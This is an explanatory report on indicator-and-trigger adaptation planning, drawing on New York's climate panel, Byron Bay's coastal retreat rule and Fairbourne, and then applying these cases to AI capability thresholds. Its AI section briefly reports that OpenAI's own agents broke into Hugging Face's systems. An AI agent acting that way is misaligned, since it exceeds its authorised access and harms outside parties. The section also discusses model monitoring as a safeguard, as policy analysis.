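The city set up the New York City Panel on Climate Change in 2008. The panel's first full report recommended "flexible adaptation pathways" for the region's critical infrastructure, such as transport and power. Its chapter *Indicators and monitoring* (Jacob, Blake and colleagues, 2010) called for indicators that would alert people to new risks, warn of thresholds, provide "decision triggers" for changing course, and show when works should start earlier or later.

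Much of the data already existed. The tide gauge at the Battery, at the southern tip of Manhattan, has records going back to 1856. The chapter lists 24 possible indicators of climate impacts, including power cuts and flooded subway lines, and agencies were already tracking 22 of them. One of the two they weren't tracking was beach erosion, which Dutch surveyors measure every year on their own coast.

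But the agencies had collected these figures for other purposes. The transportation department, for example, recorded road closures without noting how much rain had fallen. When a tornado and a downpour disabled much of the city's public transport in August 2007, nobody had rainfall readings detailed enough to explain the flooding.

Jacob and colleagues also suggested new indicators. One of the best was the share of the city's annual building permits that were for sites in current flood zones, and in those projected for the 2080s. A rising share would show, long before any flood, that the city was increasing its risk. The figure would also be cheap to collect and wouldn't depend on the weather.

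The chapter contains no trigger values. Jacob and colleagues wanted scientists and stakeholders to agree on them through a documented process. They expected some resistance to publishing the results, because an agency that reveals a weakness may face legal trouble or bad publicity. They also warned that unless institutions had the staff and money to do it, monitoring would be ad hoc or would "lose momentum" as the public turned to other concerns.

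### A permanent panel, but no duty to monitor

Two years later, the New York City Council made the panel permanent through *Local Law 42 of 2012*. Members were unpaid and had to meet at least twice a year. The law required them to recommend new climate projections within a year of each assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, and at least every three years. A task force of public agencies and private companies then had a year to list the risks and develop strategies.

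Neither body had to monitor indicators. The council had set a schedule for reviewing the projections but left out the part of the 2010 proposal meant to show when to act. Unpaid scientists can review new research twice a year, but running a data centre as well is too much to expect of them.

The panel kept working on the idea anyway. Its 2015 report discusses how to set up an indicator system, according to CIESIN's *New York City Panel Report on Climate Change (NPCC) 2015 Chapter 6* (2015), a summary by a research centre that contributed to the report. The panel reviewed what the city already monitored, identified gaps and laid out a process for filling them.

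### What NYCLIM would have measured

The panel's 2019 report gave the system a name, the New York City Climate Change Resilience Indicators and Monitoring System, or NYCLIM. As Blake, Jacob and colleagues (2019), in *Indicators and Monitoring*, describe it, agencies would send their data to processing centres, which would turn the data into indicators for the city's decision-makers. Scientists, officials and residents would choose the indicators together. There would be four types:

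| Type | What it would show | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Whether the hazard is growing | Sea level, downpours, extreme heat |
| Impacts | What the hazard does to the city | Closures of major roads by storm floods |
| Vulnerability | Who and what could be harmed | Homes in the floodplain |
| Resilience | Whether adaptation is keeping up | Subway entrances protected against floods |

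The panel wanted to cover five sectors: transport, energy, telecommunications, social infrastructure, and water and waste. It had time and accessible data for only the first two.

The candidate indicators vary a good deal in quality. One is the share of subway entrances in the flood zone that are protected, which the transit agency could calculate at the end of each year. This figure is easy to understand and depends directly on the agency's work. Subway punctuality, another candidate, depends on many things besides the climate. Figures on power cuts come from customers' calls, so they can be too low when people can't call and too high when the same person calls repeatedly.

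Blake and colleagues also recommended following the city's credit rating, which reflects independent experts' view of its finances. But the rating had stayed in the AA category since 2007, through a financial crisis and Sandy, so it is unlikely to give early warning of the next flood. Rating firms assume that the federal government will help after a disaster, and they had no separate criteria for climate risk.

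#### A reading with no consequence

The chapter includes one trial comparison of measurements with projections. In Central Park, the average temperature rose by 1.43 °F (0.8 °C) between 1971 and 2017, slightly below the panel's low estimate of 1.5 °F for the 2020s. Summers warmed by only 0.55 °F, against a low estimate of 1.8 °F, while winter warming was within the middle of the projected range.

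Blake and colleagues rightly advised caution, since natural variation has a large influence over such short periods. But they did not specify how far the measurements would have to depart from the projections, or for how long, before anyone should revise the projections or change a project. Without such a rule, one official could treat the summer figure as a reason to delay spending on heat, while another could dismiss it as noise.

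#### Who would run it?

The panel recommended that the city choose one of its agencies and an academic partner to run NYCLIM. They would manage the data, staff, funding and contact with residents, and publish regular reports on the trends. City officials could then use the reports in policy, planning and financial decisions.

How the reports would affect those decisions was still unsettled. Blake and colleagues' topics for further research included how, and to what extent, indicators could be linked to decisions about resilience. The panel had promised "decision triggers" nine years earlier. It expected the next panel to set up and evaluate the system, but still had to provide guidance for both tasks.

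### Was NYCLIM built?

There is no clear evidence that the city funded NYCLIM, appointed anyone to run it or formally dropped it. It probably lapsed as the panel's members and priorities changed.

The mayor appointed the co-chairs of the next New York City Panel on Climate Change in December 2019, and the full panel started work in June 2020. *Climate Risk and Equity*, the introduction to the panel's report (Balk, Braneon and colleagues, 2024), lists six initial workgroups, none devoted to indicators: flooding, health, equity, futures and transitions, climate science, and shared methods. The panel's summary of the concluding chapter mentions updated projections, energy and planning tools, but no monitoring system.

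The city office that worked with the panel also changed. It had three names between 2020 and early 2022, and four people in turn served as main contact or in a similar role. The panel still endorsed flexible pathways in 2024, but a monitoring system needs the same owner for decades.

Agencies may well still collect some of the indicators under other names, because they had their own reasons for collecting them. The Netherlands had a similar problem. Its institutes kept measuring, but the Signal Group did not regularly compare the readings with the plan's assumptions.

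New York City Council's *Local Law 149 of 2025* (2025) rewrote the panel's duties without requiring climate indicators. It kept a duty, in the same section of the city charter, to choose indicators of food security and report on them every year, so the council had a model for a similar climate requirement. The law also abolished the adaptation task force, whose members had commented on the proposed indicators and included the agencies and companies that held much of the data.

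### What drove action instead?

Sandy struck at the end of October 2012, about two months after the council had made the panel permanent. It killed 43 people in the city and caused about $19 billion in damage. A trigger based on mean sea level would not have warned of it, because one storm barely changes a yearly average. The main decisions fell in this order:

| Date | Event or decision |
|---|---|
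| 2010 | The panel proposes pathways and indicators |
| August 2012 | The council makes the panel permanent |
| October 2012 | Hurricane Sandy |
| June 2013 | The city publishes a plan for rebuilding and resilience |
| 2019 | The panel proposes NYCLIM |
| September 2021 | The remnants of Hurricane Ida flood the city |
| October 2021 | The council requires a citywide adaptation plan |
| September 2025 | The council replaces that requirement |

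The city had begun to prepare before the disaster, and the scientists who advised on rebuilding were already in place. But the large sums, nearly $15 billion in federal grants, came afterwards, and no reading from the panel's proposed indicators triggered their release.

#### Ten years of spending

The work was slow even with the money available. By May 2019 the city had spent 54% of $14.7 billion, according to findings by the comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, reported in *NYC Leaves Billions in Sandy Aid Unspent, Adding to Risks* (Goldman, 2019). By June 2022, a date given by BNN Bloomberg, it had spent 73%, which the New York City Comptroller's *A Decade After Sandy* (2022) puts at $11 billion.

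The two totals imply that the city spent about $1 billion a year between those dates. At that rate, the remaining $4 billion would have lasted until about 2026, fourteen years after the storm. The city was even slower to spend its own money. It had used only 13.3% of $1.9 billion in capital funds for key projects (Insurance Journal, 2022), or about $250 million.

Spending is only a rough measure of progress, because a flood wall can use up most of its budget before it protects anyone. In *Ten Years After Sandy*, the full report behind the 2022 figures, the comptroller credited the programme with repairing homes, raising electrical equipment and installing backup generators. Many projects were still far from complete, and much of the coastal protection was unfinished. Sandy brought in money quickly but did little to shorten the lead time for large works, so a city that waits for a disaster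 before starting them may be exposed to the next one for a decade or more.

#### Ida and the adaptation plan

Ida's remnants brought extreme rain rather than a storm surge, and 13 people died in the city. Five weeks later the New York City Council passed *Local Law 122 of 2021*, which required a citywide adaptation plan by September 2022 and another every ten years.

Ida can at most have hastened the law that followed it, because the bill dated from 2019. The panel's new emphasis on flooding also appears to predate Ida, since members were already discussing the scope of their workgroups in June 2021. The evidence that Sandy led to the works that followed it is much stronger, because the grants were specifically for recovery from that storm.

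### How a projection becomes a design height

The panel's work most directly affects individual construction projects. Balk and colleagues note that the city incorporated the 2015 projections into its resilience programmes and regulations. One example is the Climate Resiliency Design Guidelines, which are instructions for architects and engineers on how to allow for the future climate in city buildings and infrastructure.

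To set the height of a project in the floodplain, designers start with the level of the 1-in-100-year flood on the federal flood map. They add a safety margin, called freeboard, of 24 inches for a critical facility or 12 inches for any other. Then they add an allowance for sea-level rise, which depends on when the project's useful life will end. In the editions based on the 2015 projections, the allowances were:

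| End of useful life | Allowance for sea-level rise |
|---|---|
| Up to 2039 | 6 inches (15 cm) |
| 2040–2069 | 16 inches (41 cm) |
| 2070–2099 | 28 inches (71 cm) |
| 2100 or later | 36 inches (91 cm) |

Suppose the city is building a pumping station that should last until 2075, on a site where the map puts the flood level at 11 feet. The station is critical, so the calculation is:

design height = 11 feet + 24 inches + 28 inches = 15 feet 4 inches (4.7 m)

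If the station only had to last until 2060, the allowance would fall to 16 inches and the design height to 14 feet 4 inches. The designers look up the figures and design to the resulting height, without needing a new political decision or having to judge whether the sea has started to rise faster.

This is close to the fixed design that adaptive planning was meant to replace. The allowances come from around the middle of the panel's range. If the sea has risen 40 inches by 2075 instead of 28, the extra 12 inches will take up half of the station's safety margin. The calculation includes no date or sea level at which the owner would raise the equipment. New projections, such as the updated sea-level figures in *NPCC4*, can change the design of the next pumping station but not of one already finished.

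A fixed height is often the sensible choice for a small building. Adding an extra foot costs little during construction but a great deal afterwards, so the city would gain little by waiting for better information. Adapting in stages makes more sense for long flood walls, where extra height is expensive and may spoil the waterfront.

### Can the East Side's defences be raised later?

East Side Coastal Resiliency is a line of flood walls, gates and raised parkland along about 2.4 miles (3.9 km) of Manhattan's shore. The city planned it after Sandy, with federal recovery money covering part of the roughly $1.45 billion cost. Its designers aimed to keep out the 1-in-100-year flood of the 2050s, assuming 30 inches (76 cm) of sea-level rise. That assumption is at the high end of the panel's 2015 range and nearly twice the allowance in the guidelines for the same period.

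They also made the structure strong enough for the city to add about 2 feet (60 cm) later. This puts a pathway into practice, because the city pays for stronger foundations now and can postpone the extra height until it is needed.

It is unclear whether the city has set a trigger for adding the extra height, though one would not be difficult to calculate. Suppose raising the walls takes eight years, including finding the money, and the sea is rising 10 mm a year by then. The sea would rise another 8 cm in that time, so the trigger would be 68 cm above the panel's baseline instead of 76 cm. At 5 mm a year, it would be 72 cm. The tide gauge at the Battery could measure the rise.

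The eight years are an assumption. The original project won federal funding in 2014, and the city later expected to finish it in 2026, twelve years after the award. Raising an existing wall should be simpler than building one through a park, but the city would still have to pay for it, possibly without a recent disaster to bring in federal money. If raising the walls also took twelve years, the trigger at the faster rate would fall to 64 cm.

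### The harbour study and the city's position in 2026

Whether to build the largest option for protecting New York is mainly a federal decision. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds most large flood defences in the country, has been studying the whole harbour with the states of New York and New Jersey. In September 2022 the Corps proposed movable storm-surge barriers combined with shoreline defences, at an estimated cost of $52.6 billion. It hoped to start construction in 2030 and finish in 2044.

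Congress would have to authorise the works and pay for much of them. The study had already taken six years to produce a draft plan, partly because it stopped in 2020 for lack of funds and resumed the following year. Even on the 2022 timetable, the defences would be finished 22 years after the draft. As on the Thames, the authorities would have to commit to the works largely on the basis of projections.

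If New York built movable barriers, it would also face the Thames Barrier's problem of increasingly frequent closures. Before construction, planners could set a limit on the number of closures and a lower number that would trigger the next measure.

The law passed in 2025 requires the city to publish an adaptation plan by 22 April 2028 and another every four years, replacing the ten-year cycle set in 2021. The plan must identify highly vulnerable areas, recommend measures for them and take account of the panel's advice. It may also propose changes to zoning and building codes.

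The council shortened the interval between plans but lengthened the maximum interval between projections from three years to seven, so the city could now prepare one of its four-yearly plans without new projections from the panel. This may make little difference in practice, because the panel's full reports have come out four or five years apart (in 2010, 2015, 2019 and 2024), and the panel must still issue projections within a year of each IPCC assessment.

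New York's adaptation plan will therefore depend on a scheduled review, as the Thames and Dutch plans mostly do. If the Battery gauge showed sea level rise accelerating markedly in 2029, the law would not require the city to respond before the 2032 plan. Officials can still put indicators and triggers into the 2028 plan, and the extra 2 feet on the East Side would be a good first use for them.

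## What happened in other places, and what do wider surveys find?

From 1988 the council in Byron Bay, a resort town in New South Wales, Australia, let people build near an eroding beach on condition that they moved the building once the edge of the dune came within a set trigger distance. By 2011 erosion may have reached that distance at eight properties, but the council knew of no owner who had moved a building. In 2016 it agreed to let the owners keep their sea walls.

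### The rule at Byron Bay

The properties are at Belongil Beach, which the state government lists as an erosion hotspot. According to CoastAdapt's *Byron Shire Council*, a summary by council officer Catherine Knight, the council used a 1978 state study to divide the coast into three precincts. To apply the rule, it measures distances from the erosion escarpment, the steep face that waves cut into the dune.

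| Precinct | Distance that triggers removal | What owners may build |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate hazard | 20 m | Small modular buildings that a four-wheel drive can tow |
| 50-year hazard | 50 m | Houses that can be moved by road |
| 100-year hazard | 50 m | Buildings that can be moved or demolished |

Byron Shire Council's *Development Control Plan 2010* (2011) sets a binding trigger in the two precincts further inland. Planning consent for a building ends if the escarpment comes within 50 m of it, and the owner must then remove the building. The council's director of works decides where the escarpment is, and a restriction on the property title warns future buyers. New Zealand councils have struggled with who declares that a trigger has been reached and how buyers find out.

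The wording for the immediate precinct is looser. It forbids any building within 20 m of the escarpment and requires owners to remove everything before the sea damages it, but it does not end the consent automatically. Knight's summary still describes 20 m as the trigger for relocation.

The council also kept the lead time very short. Under the 2011 rules, a new house in the immediate precinct can have at most three modules, each weighing no more than 5 tonnes with its towing gear. The owner must show that three people with one vehicle could remove the house in 12 hours without mains electricity, and must store the equipment on the site. In May 2009 a storm cut the dune back by more than 5 m in front of one property. Even if a storm cut it back by 10 m, about twice as much, a house 20 m from the edge would still have 10 m left, which is ample for a 12-hour removal.

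The main gap was that the conditions applied only to new building work, so they did not cover houses unaltered since 1988.

### Rocks, sandbags and an injunction

Owners began defending their land long before the council checked the distances. During a storm in 1999, residents dumped rocks in front of their homes under an emergency order from the police. In *Inquiry into Climate Change and the Environmental Impacts on Coastal Communities*, its submission to a federal inquiry, Byron Shire Council called the dumping a major breach of its policy that it had no legal power to stop. The state later changed the law so that emergency services could not order works that contradicted a coastal management plan.

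The council then built defences of its own. In 2001 it gave itself permission to build an interim sandbag wall at Belongil, partly on private land. A storm in May 2009 destroyed most of the wall. Two of the landowners behind it, John and Anne Vaughan, hired a contractor, who began unloading large rocks nearby to build a new barrier.

The council went to court and within days won an injunction stopping the work until further order. In *Byron Shire Council v Vaughan, Vaughan v Byron Shire Council* (Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, 2009), a state coastal engineer accepted that the rocks would probably protect the land, but expected them to damage the beach and worsen erosion further along. The owners' own expert also thought that protecting only one property would leave its neighbours to erode. The judge did not have to decide whether the Vaughans' house should be removed, because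 the council had not asked for that. In a later settlement, the council let the Vaughans rebuild the wall with sandbags, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

The injunction shows that the council could act quickly to stop a wall, but enforcing the retreat rule meant ordering people to remove their homes.

### What the council found in 2011

In an audit that ended in May 2011, the council surveyed the escarpment and measured how far each building stood from it. CoastAdapt gives the results for the 28 beachfront properties:

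| Conditions on the property | Properties | Trigger possibly reached | Known to have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the whole of a new building | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Only on an extension or alteration | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| None | 12 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Seventeen structures stood within 20 m of the escarpment, 13 of them within 10 m. The council wrote to tell the owners how far their structures were from the escarpment.

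Half of the 16 properties with conditions may have reached the trigger, and the council's recorded response was a letter. That count is uncertain because the audit was a survey, not a legal finding about each consent. The results also stop in 2011, so an owner may have moved a building since.

The rule did influence what people built when they needed a permit. All 16 of those properties had some modular or relocatable construction, which owners and planners had designed within the rules. But the rule apparently failed when owners had to give something up.

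In May 2010 the council adopted a draft coastal plan that called for an enforcement policy on retreat and would have prevented residents from building protective works. The state minister sent the draft back for changes, and the council withdrew it in March 2011, shortly before the audit ended. The owners later claimed in court that the council withdrew it because of their lawsuits and because it feared for its insurance cover. The Supreme Court of New South Wales recorded that claim in *Ralph Lauren 57 v Byron Shire Council* (2016) but did not rule on whether it was true.

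### The lawsuit and the settlement

Owners at Belongil sued the council for damages in 2010, and by 2016 the case had fourteen plaintiffs. The council had built an artificial headland with a rock wall near the town centre in the 1960s and 1970s, and the owners argued that this had caused the erosion by starving their beach of sand. They also argued that the council had a duty to protect them from the damage and had failed to do so, partly through planned retreat.

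In March 2016 the judge let the owners expand their claim and refused the council's request to strike out the parts about its retreat policy. The ruling was procedural and did not establish who had caused the erosion. But the council now faced a trial in which its retreat policy could count as evidence of negligence.

The two sides settled in August. Dobney (2016) reported in *Byron council settles Belongil court cases* that the council admitted no liability, its insurers paid, and its policy of planned retreat officially stayed the same. But the terms favour keeping the walls. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Ralph Lauren 57 v. Byron Shire Council*, the council needs the plaintiffs' consent to remove existing walls on their land. Owners who wanted to add to a wall had a year to apply and another year after approval to build. After that, they can't propose repairs or additions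 until 20 years have passed, and approval isn't guaranteed.

The settlement did not give the owners everything they wanted. In January 2017 three of them applied to strengthen their failing walls with 900 tonnes of rock, and a state panel refused. The Land and Environment Court rejected their appeal in December 2018 (The Fifth Estate, *Private property owners lose epic Byron Bay seawall case*). Corkill (2020), in *Landowners' Appeal of Seawalls Refusal Unsuccessful*, identifies public access to the beach as the main reason. The owners could therefore keep their walls but not rebuild them in rock. No measured distance triggered a requirement to move, and what happens when the walls fail will depend on the sea.

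### Why did the trigger fail?

The council blamed a lack of resources and, at times, a lack of legal support from the state. The state's new standard planning template also did not suit a policy of retreat. In its submission to the federal inquiry, the council complained that the template allowed houses in nearly every zone except those for environmental protection, and that in those zones councils had to let owners apply to build erosion defences.

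That explanation is only partly convincing, because the courts had supported the council for years. According to The Echo's *Planned retreat defendable* (2016), which reports on a paper by Knight, landowners brought several cases over planned retreat between 1989 and 2006, and the council won them all. However, consultants from the University of New South Wales described the favourable rulings as concerning how far back new development must stand. Refusing a permit is much easier to defend than taking away a home somebody already lives in, and the council seems never to have tested its power to do the latter in court.

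The same consultants estimated that retreat would cost 43 million Australian dollars, according to The Echo's *Byron council considers $34m seawall for Belongil* (2016). Landowners would bear 69% of this and the public 31%, or about $13 million. UNSW Water Research Laboratory's *Coastal hazard management study Byron Bay embayment* (2013) explains the split. People who bought before 1988 would receive compensation, while later buyers would bear their own losses because the council had warned them through its rule. The principle is fair, but the consultants were still presenting it as an option 25 years after the rule began. Later buyers therefore faced large losses, and the council had no agreed fund to compensate earlier ones.

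Enforcement was harder to justify because the removal requirement didn't cover every house on the beach. If the council had made five owners remove their houses, other houses would have stayed because their owners had never renovated. Some neighbours already had rock walls, and the council had put sandbags in front of others, so an owner told to leave could reasonably ask why the people next door were being protected.

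The indicator also had a weakness that sea level does not, because an owner can stop the escarpment from moving by piling rocks against it. If a house stands 55 m from the edge and the dune is retreating by 1 m a year, the owner has five years before the consent ends, or much longer if a wall goes up in the fourth. The council tried to prevent this by banning rock and concrete in protective works, but many of the walls at Belongil were already there. An indicator has to be policed as well as measured when the people who would lose from a trigger can influence the reading.

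Byron Bay is unusual because few councils are accused of causing the erosion they are asking people to retreat from. Without the headland, the owners would have had a weaker claim and the council might have held out longer. But the council had failed to enforce the rule for years before the settlement, and the other obstacles (a private loss, uneven coverage and no fund) could arise almost anywhere.

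### Fairbourne: a date instead of a distance

Fairbourne is a low-lying coastal village of several hundred residents in Gwynedd, north-west Wales. Under the shoreline management plan for west Wales, which Gwynedd Council adopted in 2013, the authorities would hold the present line of defence until about 2025, manage a gradual withdrawal over the next thirty years, and stop defending the village by about 2055. Press reports often give the final year as 2054.

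The date stands in for a physical condition, because planners derived it from projections of how fast the sea would rise. If the sea rises faster or slower than projected, the date should move, like the sell-by dates in pathway planning. But homeowners and banks can plan around a year much more easily than around a sea level that nobody expects for decades.

When the policy became widely known in 2014, residents reported that house prices had fallen and that buyers could not get mortgages. The fall is hard to measure precisely because the village has so few sales. Prices fell because a 25-year mortgage taken out in 2030 would end just as the defences did, and Britain has no general scheme to compensate people who lose homes to the sea. Residents therefore began to bear the cost of retreat about forty years before it was due.

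Byron Bay's council warned buyers through a condition on the title but did not act on it. In Fairbourne, the announcement alone did harm before the sea had forced anyone out. Either case gives other councils good reason not to publish a retreat trigger until they can also say who will pay.

### Has anyone enforced a retreat trigger as written?

There is no known documented case of an authority making people leave occupied homes because erosion had reached a distance set in advance. Such a case may exist in local permit files, particularly if the owner left without a dispute, because disputes produce many more records than compliance does. Gisborne's distances at Wainui Beach are similar in design, but it is unclear whether the sea has reached them. The Amberley Beach community is preparing to move, but no trigger has been published.

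Authorities do act on numerical triggers when the action benefits people. Under the Dutch coastline rule, residents get a wider beach and the state pays. At Byron Bay, a few people would have lost their homes if authorities had acted on the same kind of measurement. Both rules had clear numbers and short lead times, so those features can't explain why only the Dutch rule led to works.

### Are most triggers not yet due, or do authorities avoid them?

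FitzGerald's review and the later one by Lawrence and colleagues both found a gap between plans and action. This may be because the method is so new that most triggers have not been reached, or because authorities are avoiding commitments that would later bind them.

Counting how many plans have been carried out doesn't distinguish plans that failed from plans that aren't due yet. Suppose a hundred authorities adopted plans ten years ago, with triggers spread evenly over the following 60 years. About 17 of those triggers would have been reached by now. If two had led to works, a reviewer who counted all the plans would report that 2% had been carried out, which sounds like failure even though most were not yet due. Two out of 17 is a more useful figure, but to calculate it the reviewer needs to know which triggers were reached, and few authorities publish that.

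Three other kinds of evidence are more helpful.

Some programmes have not set trigger values. The Dutch Signal Group set none for its eight indicators, New York's panel promised triggers in 2010 but had none by 2019, and Hawke's Bay has thresholds but no triggers. The fact that a trigger is far off explains why nobody has acted on it, but not why nobody has set its value. Not knowing which measure comes next only partly excuses this, because provisional values could still be set.

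An adaptation plan can be judged partly by whether its early steps happen on time. Even if a barrier isn't needed until 2070, its road map and funding plan may be due now. A distant main trigger is a poor excuse for repeatedly missing these smaller deadlines. On the Thames, the maintenance programme is finished, but the investment strategy appears to be late.

The most direct test of these plans is what happens when a trigger is reached, and the two clearest results conflict. Rijkswaterstaat usually adds sand, and publishes its reasons when it doesn't. Byron Shire Council sent letters and later agreed to leave the walls in place. An authority can also revise a trigger when reaching it would be awkward, so it matters whether the revision comes before or after the monitoring result, and whether it rests on new evidence.

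On this evidence, "not yet due" is a good explanation for the large barriers and walls, whose thresholds are decades away. It does not explain the missing numbers, and it does not explain Byron Bay at all. Avoidance seems most likely where a trigger would impose a visible loss on a few identifiable people and nobody has agreed to compensate them. That conclusion relies heavily on one Australian beach, and it would be weaker if other councils had enforced similar permit conditions without a dispute. Searching their files for consents whose trigger distances the sea has already passed would show whether they had.

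## What does this suggest for AI policy based on indicators?

AI developers and governments already use indicators to decide when a model needs extra precautions. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI concluded that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached a published danger level for hacking, and limited access to those abilities. Anthropic may also have reached a threshold that autumn, for how much AI speeds up its own research, but people who know the evidence disagree. The flood cases are most useful for deciding who should declare that a threshold has been reached and what must follow, and less useful for working out how to measure something that changes within months. The lessons drawn from them for AI are inferences, not findings by AI researchers.

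### Which indicators does AI policy use?

A developer's safety framework is a company policy that names dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one requires. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. At its Critical level for cybersecurity, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model with suitable tools and access could discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with no human directing it at every stage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI research. The company reaches it when AI speeds up its work so much that two years of progress take one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.)

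The European Union chose a quantity that is easier to calculate. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. This rule comes closest to a binding trigger because the duties apply once a model passes the threshold, without a new political decision, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

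Training compute has some of the advantages of sea level as an indicator. It is close to the cause of the risk, and developers can estimate it before training begins. But it can miss a change in capability. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) pointed out that recent gains in reasoning had come largely without bigger training runs.

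The best-known measurement of AI capability is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating success to task length.

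| Arrangement | Indicator | Stated value | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Hacking ability | A description in words | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy | Speed of AI research | Two years of progress in one | Tighter security and internal monitoring |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10^25 operations | Legal duties |
| METR's time horizon | Length of tasks | None | Nothing automatic |

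Several writers have argued that AI policy should be adaptive. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) draws on ecological management.

 

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) comes nearest to the flood literature, recommending that policymakers borrow adaptive management from climate policy and environmental governance. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats AI policies as provisional, with ways to revise or reverse them built in from the start. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) argues for adaptive risk management and regulation that accounts for several scenarios. Pathways planning makes the general idea more specific by attaching a threshold, a lead time and a trigger to each measure.

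### Can anyone keep the measurements going?

The tide gauge at the Battery in New York has records from 1856, and a gauge can measure a sea level one metre higher as easily as today's. AI tests, by contrast, become less informative as models improve, because once a model completes nearly all the tasks, testers can no longer tell how much better it is than the last one. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026).

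Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's central estimate of the model's time horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If the horizon doubles every four months, the two ends of that interval are about fifteen months of progress apart.

METR worked on the problem, and in November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, according to The Information, as cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model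 capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". At the reported pace, the horizon would triple in the six months that passed between the notice and the update.

New tasks also change the scale. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, though the models had not changed. METR (2026) attributed the difference to a slightly different mix of task difficulty. The 2005 change in the Dutch reference level had a similar effect on Voortman's sea-level series, but other researchers could find and correct that error because the gauge was still measuring the same thing.

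The growth rate of AI time horizons is easier to establish than their level, which is the opposite of the situation on the coast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling times moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Caution is also warranted because, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A policy that starts new precautions at a fixed number of hours would therefore depend on the level, which is the less certain measurement.

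### How early would a trigger have to be?

Anthropic plans to have tighter security and fuller internal monitoring in place by the time it reaches its research threshold. In flood planning, this point would also be a threshold, like the Thames Barrier's limit of 50 closures a year, rather than a trigger for starting work, so the company has to start before reaching it.

One of Anthropic's goals shows roughly how long such work takes. In February 2026 it set a target of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, nearly three months early. The work took about seven and a half months, or nearly two doublings of METR's time horizon.

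For an indicator that doubles at a steady rate, the sea-wall formula becomes:

trigger = threshold ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a government wants a safeguard ready before models can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work. The safeguard takes eight months to build, and the length of task that models can do doubles every four months. That length will double twice during construction, so the government must start building when it reaches 160 ÷ 4 = 40 hours. If the doubling time falls to two months, there will be four doublings, and the trigger drops to 160 ÷ 16 = 10 hours. In May, METR could not have measured a 40-hour trigger reliably, and the interval around its estimate for Opus 4.6 was so wide that the model might already have passed it.

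OpenAI has proposed a threshold closer to the flood planners' idea. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company suggested industry-wide limits on capability on 30 November, the first of which would depend on whether developers can still monitor a model's behaviour reliably. This would set the threshold at the point where an existing safeguard stops working, much as Dutch planners asked how much sea-level rise a dike could withstand.

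The proposed indicator is weaker than the threshold. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, and the proposal doesn't settle how it would be enforced. By the five criteria that Haasnoot and colleagues used, perplexity is easy to measure, but it is unlikely to convince people and is poorly connected to an institution able to act.

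### Did reaching a threshold lead to action?

OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest case. The signal came in August, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra had reached it and said the classification required stronger safeguards. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Because a company document gives the finding as the reason for the action, the evidence that one led to the other is stronger than for most flood plans.

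But OpenAI was also responding to an incident in July, when its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It gave that incident and the evidence about Astra as its two reasons for strengthening its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself as Astra approached the threshold. The revision may well be an improvement, since the incident had exposed real weaknesses. But a company that changes its rules just as a model reaches a threshold should publish the old and new versions side by side, with its reasons, as Rijkswaterstaat does when it leaves a beach alone.

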